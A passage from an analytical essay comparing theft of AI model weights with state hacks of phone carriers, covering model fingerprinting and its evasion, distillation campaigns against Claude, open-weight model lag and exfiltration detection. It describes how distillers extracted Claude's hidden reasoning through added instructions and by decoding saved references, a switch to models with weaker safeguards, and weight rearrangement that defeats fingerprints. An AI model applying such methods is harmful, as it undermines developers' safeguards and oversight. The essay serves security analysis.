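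*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combined this test with three related ones. On the simple test, a compressed copy of an openly available model scored 0.998 against the original, where 1 is a perfect match. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Using all four tests on other public models, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 descendants and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with wrong parents.

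Those samples are small. If the comparisons are independent, a true false-alarm rate of almost 3% could still produce zero false alarms in 107, and a true detection rate of about 80% could still produce 13 detections out of 13. The tool also failed to match a model whose developers had extended it from 32 layers to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir had left this case out of the scores because they expected it to fail.

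This method requires the suspect model's weights. If the developer can only query the suspect model online, it has to work from the answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) did this in *Stemma* by looking for shared mistakes. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently got wrong in an unusual way, then counted how often the suspect picked the same wrong answers. With one of Alibaba's Qwen models as the original, a known descendant matched it on 39 of the 40 questions and an unrelated model matched it on 10.

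Across 770 pairs of public models, Zhang and colleagues' test recognized 87.8% of related pairs when set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs by mistake. Four older methods recognized between 7% and 19%. Much of the gap was due to differences in how questions were formatted for some models. With one format throughout, the best older method recognized 82% and the new test 90%.

Even a 1% false alarm rate makes matches unreliable in a wide search. If a developer tested 1,000 unrelated models and one stolen one, it would expect ten false alarms, and any given match would have only about an 8% chance of being the stolen model. But few companies can run a frontier model, so the developer might need to test only 20 suspects. It would then expect one false alarm in every five searches.

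A thief who expects these tests can try to defeat them. Zhang and colleagues assumed that nobody had altered the suspect model to evade detection. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberately rearranging the weights defeats three of their four tests, and cite *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) as evidence that attacks can beat fingerprints once thought robust. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that even ordinary retraining clearly weakened two older weight-based fingerprints in some models, although its new method held up.

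Fingerprints can also support a false accusation of theft. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) warns that some existing methods are vulnerable to false claims of ownership and proposes its own method as a remedy.

A match in the answers doesn't prove that anyone stole the weights, because the shared-mistakes test also counts distilled models as relatives. The suspect model's owner may only have trained it on the original's replies. Comparing the weights can help, because a distilled model's weights are unrelated to the original's.

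Developers can also mark their models' replies in a way that can show up in models trained on those replies. In the most realistic setting that *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tested, its method identified 55% of such models with no false alarms, compared with 24% for an older technique.

A strong match between two models' weights may not settle a dispute over copying. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between one measure of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model and the same measure in a Qwen model. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the connection, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Alibaba had published the Qwen weights, but a developer accusing someone of stealing secret weights would find it even harder to convince outsiders, who couldn't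 check the claim without some access to the developer's model.

### A model that stays private

All these tests need either the suspect model's weights or its answers to chosen questions. A state that runs a stolen model on its own isolated computers provides neither. Investigators who examine a hacked computer might find code the model wrote, but that code wouldn't give them its answers to the 40 questions.

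A state that steals a model could let a company release a version of it, but has little reason to do so. The release would give the model to the state's rivals and let the original developer test it by fingerprinting and learn that its security had failed. Fingerprinting is therefore much better at catching companies that want customers than at catching intelligence services, and finding no match in any public model would be almost no evidence about whether a state has the weights.

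### Which form of the claim survives

Some thefts are detected. An undelivered text message exposed a very well-hidden program in Athens, and T-Mobile found its intruders within days.

Victims found out late in most of the known cases in which the intruder wanted to stay hidden. The same may well be true of state thefts in general, but nobody can check this without knowing how many thefts remain undiscovered.

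The evidence best supports the claim that victims often can't tell how much an intruder took, even after they find the intrusion. Greek investigators knew which phones the intruders had tapped but not which calls anyone had heard. Gemalto and The Intercept disagreed about how many keys the agencies had stolen. In early December 2024, US officials were still unsure how far Salt Typhoon had reached. AT&T announced later that month that its networks were clear, according to Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024). Simon explained that such assurances are hard to give because, when intruders have been inside for a long time, the victim may never learn how they got in and so can't be confident that they are gone.

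Some companies have been able to establish afterwards what happened. AT&T could count the accounts whose call records criminals took from its cloud storage. T-Mobile could reconstruct what its intruders did because it had detailed logs and only a few days to review.

Model weights could be another exception, because a thief needs nearly the whole file. A developer with trustworthy records of all its outgoing network traffic could work out whether enough data had left to contain a complete model, even a compressed one. A carrier can't do this for a wiretap target list, which is small enough to hide in a second of ordinary traffic.

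## Where the comparison fails

Model weights also differ from what carriers hold in ways unrelated to size. Some differences give a state less reason to steal weights, and others make a theft harder to stop or repair.

### Knowledge and capability

Carriers' data is valuable because it is about particular people. A foreign intelligence service can use one laptop to check a stolen list of wiretap targets against its agents' phone numbers and learn the same day whether any of them are on it. Model weights don't contain this information. The service can use them for tasks such as finding software flaws, but only while it has chips to run them on.

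Stolen model weights are therefore worth more to a state with more spare chips. As an invented example, suppose one copy of a model runs on 25 chips and does the work of ten analysts. A state with 25,000 spare chips gets the equivalent of 10,000 analysts, and a state with 250 gets 100. A stolen list of wiretap targets would be equally valuable to both states if they had the same number of agents at risk.

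Using stolen weights requires chips, so weights are less attractive than carrier data to most states, though not to those with plenty of chips. The need for chips also lets the United States respond after a theft by restricting chip exports, which can slow a thief's use of a stolen model but can't keep a thief from reading stolen carrier data.

### Distillation as a substitute

A state that can't steal a model may be able to imitate it. In distillation, a company sends a model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

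In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The companies got around American restrictions partly by using "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

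The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Five are also on the agencies' list. Anthropic left out StepFun and added Xiaomi and SenseTime. It gave totals for five of the seven:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
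| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Its total number of exchanges was about 15,000 times the 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic treats as enough for a successful distillation attack. But Alibaba and Zhipu didn't train on every exchange. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its internal systems.

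The companies particularly wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which Anthropic tries to hide. Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning in its reply by adding an instruction to each request. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

The agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, citing the campaigns' scale and sophistication. That scale and sophistication are good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but they don't show how good the companies' models would be without it. Before the advisory, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) had pointed out that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any one company, and a count of exchanges can't show that either.

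Distillation gives a state less reason to steal weights, since it requires no break-in. But the developer can see the traffic and interfere with it. The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' replies to suspected distillers, and a company can't alter the replies of a stolen copy.

Distillation can also expose information about the distiller's own customers. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with China's army, wanted help analyzing CCTV footage of a single person. Another exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. If these companies had run stolen weights on their own computers, Anthropic would have seen none of this.

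### What distillation leaves behind

In an April 2026 memo quoted by Defense One (2026), the White House science office wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The shortfall can be hard to see. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student (the model being trained) can match its teacher's main test score and still lose other abilities that made the teacher reliable.

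*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teacher models that had learned the answers to a benchmark, and teachers with a backdoor that made them refuse requests containing a trigger. Student models then trained on the teachers' replies to unrelated prompts. Knowledge of the benchmark passed to the students, but the backdoor mostly didn't. It passed on much better when students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next fragment of text. A company distilling through an ordinary account usually gets only the text. Someone with the weights can compute all the probabilities, so a thief could also make better imitations than a customer can.

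A distiller also can't copy what the model won't output. Zhipu tried to extract the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may show the effect of such gaps. The agencies wrote that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave Kimi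 K3 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to build working attacks. It never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best models reached it for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak hacking results. Zhipu's experience supports this, but time may also have been a factor. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 on July 16, so Moonshot had only a few weeks to train on Fable's answers. Anthropic's research also found that distilling a frontier model can help with dangerous biology and hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. Still, the institutes tested the American models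 with their outside safeguards switched off, as a thief would run them, so the difference in scores roughly indicates how much hacking ability a state could gain by stealing weights instead of using Kimi K3.

### Models anyone can download

A state can also wait for someone to publish a model of similar ability. Estimates of how long that takes include *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AISI, and *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI. The table also includes two assessments by CAISI.

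| Estimate by | Model | Ability | Months behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | Overall | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

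The groups used different tests, so small differences between their estimates don't mean much, but all of the estimates are in months. On these figures, stealing weights would more likely save a state four to eight months than erase the "potentially years of technological advantage" that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns about.

It could save more if the stolen model was a large step forward. AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch's October estimate puts GLM 5.3 level with closed models from April or earlier, before Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. That casts doubt on the security blogger's view that GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, at least at hacking.

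Distillation and open models are linked as substitutes for stolen weights, because several companies that publish leading open models are on the agencies' list. If American developers stopped distillation, open models might fall further behind, and stolen weights would be worth more.

A target list has no such substitute. A foreign service can't reconstruct it by asking a carrier millions of questions, and last year's list won't include an agent whom the FBI discovered this month. The police have another copy, but the service would have to steal that too. Call records have partial substitutes, because a service can learn some of the same things by hacking individual phones or buying location data from advertising companies.

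Because model weights have substitutes, they are less attractive to steal than a list of wiretap targets. Substitutes matter least for models that a developer withholds from the public. Anthropic hadn't seen anyone try to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, so a state that wanted those models' abilities would have had a stronger reason to steal the weights.

### Shelf life

Waiting is an option only because models go out of date so quickly. Once an open model matches a stolen one, the thief no longer has an advantage over other states. The stolen model keeps its abilities, so if it translates intercepted calls well today, it will still do so in five years. Its value for hacking falls faster, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws it can find.

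Carriers' secrets generally stay useful longer than model weights. A subscriber key works until the carrier replaces the SIM card, and it can still decrypt old recordings afterward. A target list becomes outdated as taps start and stop, but a record of past surveillance can expose informants for years. Imagine that in 2019 a foreign intelligence service's courier gave his new phone number to only four colleagues, and the FBI began tapping it two days later. If the service gets the list in 2029, it can still infer that one of the four was probably an informant, who may still work there.

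Weights lose their value quickly, which makes them less attractive to steal and easier to defend, because even a delay reduces what the thief gains. A three-month delay would do almost nothing to protect the informant, but if a model's value falls steadily to zero over seven months, a thief who needs the first three months to copy it gets only about a third of the total, or (4/7)².

The counter-argument is that a few months could matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a state and has a model that triples its pace of research. Over the next six months, the developer makes 18 months of progress at the old pace and the state makes six, so the lead grows to 18 months. If the state steals the model at the start and gets the same speed-up, the lead disappears, and the theft has saved the state 18 months instead of six. If a shortage of chips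 limits the state to a speed-up of 1.5, the theft still saves nine months.

This argument depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If the model makes research only 1.2 times faster, the theft saves about seven months, hardly more than the original lead. It also applies best to a model that a developer uses for its own research, like Anthropic's Model 2. For ordinary commercial models, the short shelf life probably matters more.

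### One copy or continued access

Wiretapping works only while access lasts. When T-Mobile's staff cut the cable to their intruders, the intruders lost whatever they might have collected afterward. A thief who has finished copying a model's weights still has them after the developer discovers the break-in and closes it. Stolen target lists and call records also remain useful, but the thief has to return to learn about new taps and calls.

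The weights thief does have to stay long enough to finish the theft. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a model server's work is very predictable. It multiplies matrices and sends out text, so other activity should stand out.

If defenders have a 1% chance each day of finding an intruder, they have about a 12% chance of catching one who needs 13 days, a 61% chance for one who needs 93 days, and an 88% chance for one who taps phones for seven months.

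A single theft of weights is therefore harder to stop than a long wiretap, and the developer cannot undo it. But a state that wants to keep up with the frontier has to steal a new model every few months, so it needs lasting access to the developer, much as a wiretapper needs lasting access to a carrier. If each theft takes 13 days, four thefts carry a 41% chance of discovery.

### A legal duty and a commercial choice

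American carriers have to maintain wiretap access for investigators, even if they think it is too dangerous. American AI developers have no comparable duty to give outsiders access to their weights. They can isolate a model, offer it to a few customers or keep it to themselves, as Anthropic does with Model 2.

These choices cost money. A developer that withholds its best model has to compete with a weaker one, and if rivals are only months behind, it may lose the chance to sell the better model while it is still the best. Even so, a developer that accepts the cost can remove many routes to its weights, which makes the weights easier to defend than a wiretap system.

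Governments may reduce this freedom as they come to depend on the models. In June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that requires companies to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying AI systems that American forces depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The memorandum directs agencies to protect frontier models from theft, and it doesn't give outsiders access to weights. But a developer that found a serious flaw in a model the military was using might have to wait for permission to change it.

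### Who loses, and what they can undo

A breach at a carrier mostly harms other people, such as customers whose contacts become known or investigators whose suspects disappear. The carrier may have to pay for new SIM cards, but it doesn't suffer the consequences of a failed espionage investigation. The country therefore has more to gain from the carrier's spending on security than the carrier does.

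AI developers own the weights a thief would take, which should make them more careful than carriers, but this incentive is weakest against spies. A developer may lose customers if a criminal publishes the weights, but not if a state runs them secretly. The developer might lose very little money from a theft that nobody discovers, while the people and organizations the state hacks bear most of the loss.

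Carriers can repair some of the damage by removing false taps and issuing new SIM cards, and the police may be able to protect an exposed informant if they find out in time. But nobody can make a recorded call or an old contact secret again.

A developer can't recall stolen weights, and a theft also leaves defenders less time to prepare. AISI argues that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders a chance to prepare. If a state steals a model on the day it is ready, defenders who expected to have four to seven months have no time, at least against that state.

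A developer whose model weights are stolen can still reduce the harm by helping defenders use the same model to fix flaws, even if it doesn't know who the thief is. A carrier that loses a list of old surveillance orders can't reduce the harm this way, because patching its systems later can't make the list secret again.

### From hacked carriers to stolen weights

The differences so far affect whether a state would want weights and what happens if it gets them. People also use the carrier intrusions to argue that states are able to take weights, reasoning that since Chinese hackers got into carriers, they can get into AI developers too.

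Carriers were unusually good targets. Many grew by buying other companies and connecting their networks, and some still run decades-old equipment. T-Mobile, whose network was newer, found its intruders within days.

There are also many carriers to attack. A group with a 10% chance against each of 80 carriers would get into about eight, and almost certainly at least one. With the same chance against each of five AI developers, it would have a 41% chance of getting into at least one. A long list of victims is therefore compatible with a fairly low chance of success against any one company. Salt Typhoon's success rate against large carriers was probably far above 10%, though, because it breached at least nine major American providers and the country doesn't have many more.

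AI developers have less old equipment than phone companies, but they are adding computers and staff quickly and depend on many suppliers. A flaw in one supplier's platform gave contractors access to Mythos Preview. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights from crime groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A state that would accept any of several models can attack the developer with the weakest protection.

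Getting into the network is also only part of stealing model weights. Most of the spies who attacked carriers needed small files or control of a function already in the network. No known carrier intruder had to send out a terabyte despite a limit on outgoing traffic, continuing until the file was nearly complete.

The history of carrier hacks is much better evidence about intent. States have spent years inside private companies' networks to get assets that are valuable in bulk, so it would be surprising if they ignored model weights they considered valuable enough. But this history can't show how much states value weights, especially since distillation and open models provide part of the same benefit.

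Some evidence of interest in AI developers is more direct. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and quotes a regulatory filing in which Anthropic wrote that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its own employees. None of this proves that a state has tried to take weights. A fake applicant may only want a salary, and someone who bugs a meeting room may be after business plans. The distillation campaigns show that Chinese companies badly want what American models can do, but those companies used fake accounts, which is very different from breaking into a guarded network.

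The record of carrier breaches shows that capable states can get into large companies with professional security teams and stay hidden for months or years, but it isn't enough to estimate the odds of a theft from a particular AI developer.

Evidence about the AI developers themselves is more useful for that. The December 2026 security assessments and Anthropic's exclusion of state attackers would be reasons for concern even if no state had ever hacked a phone company.
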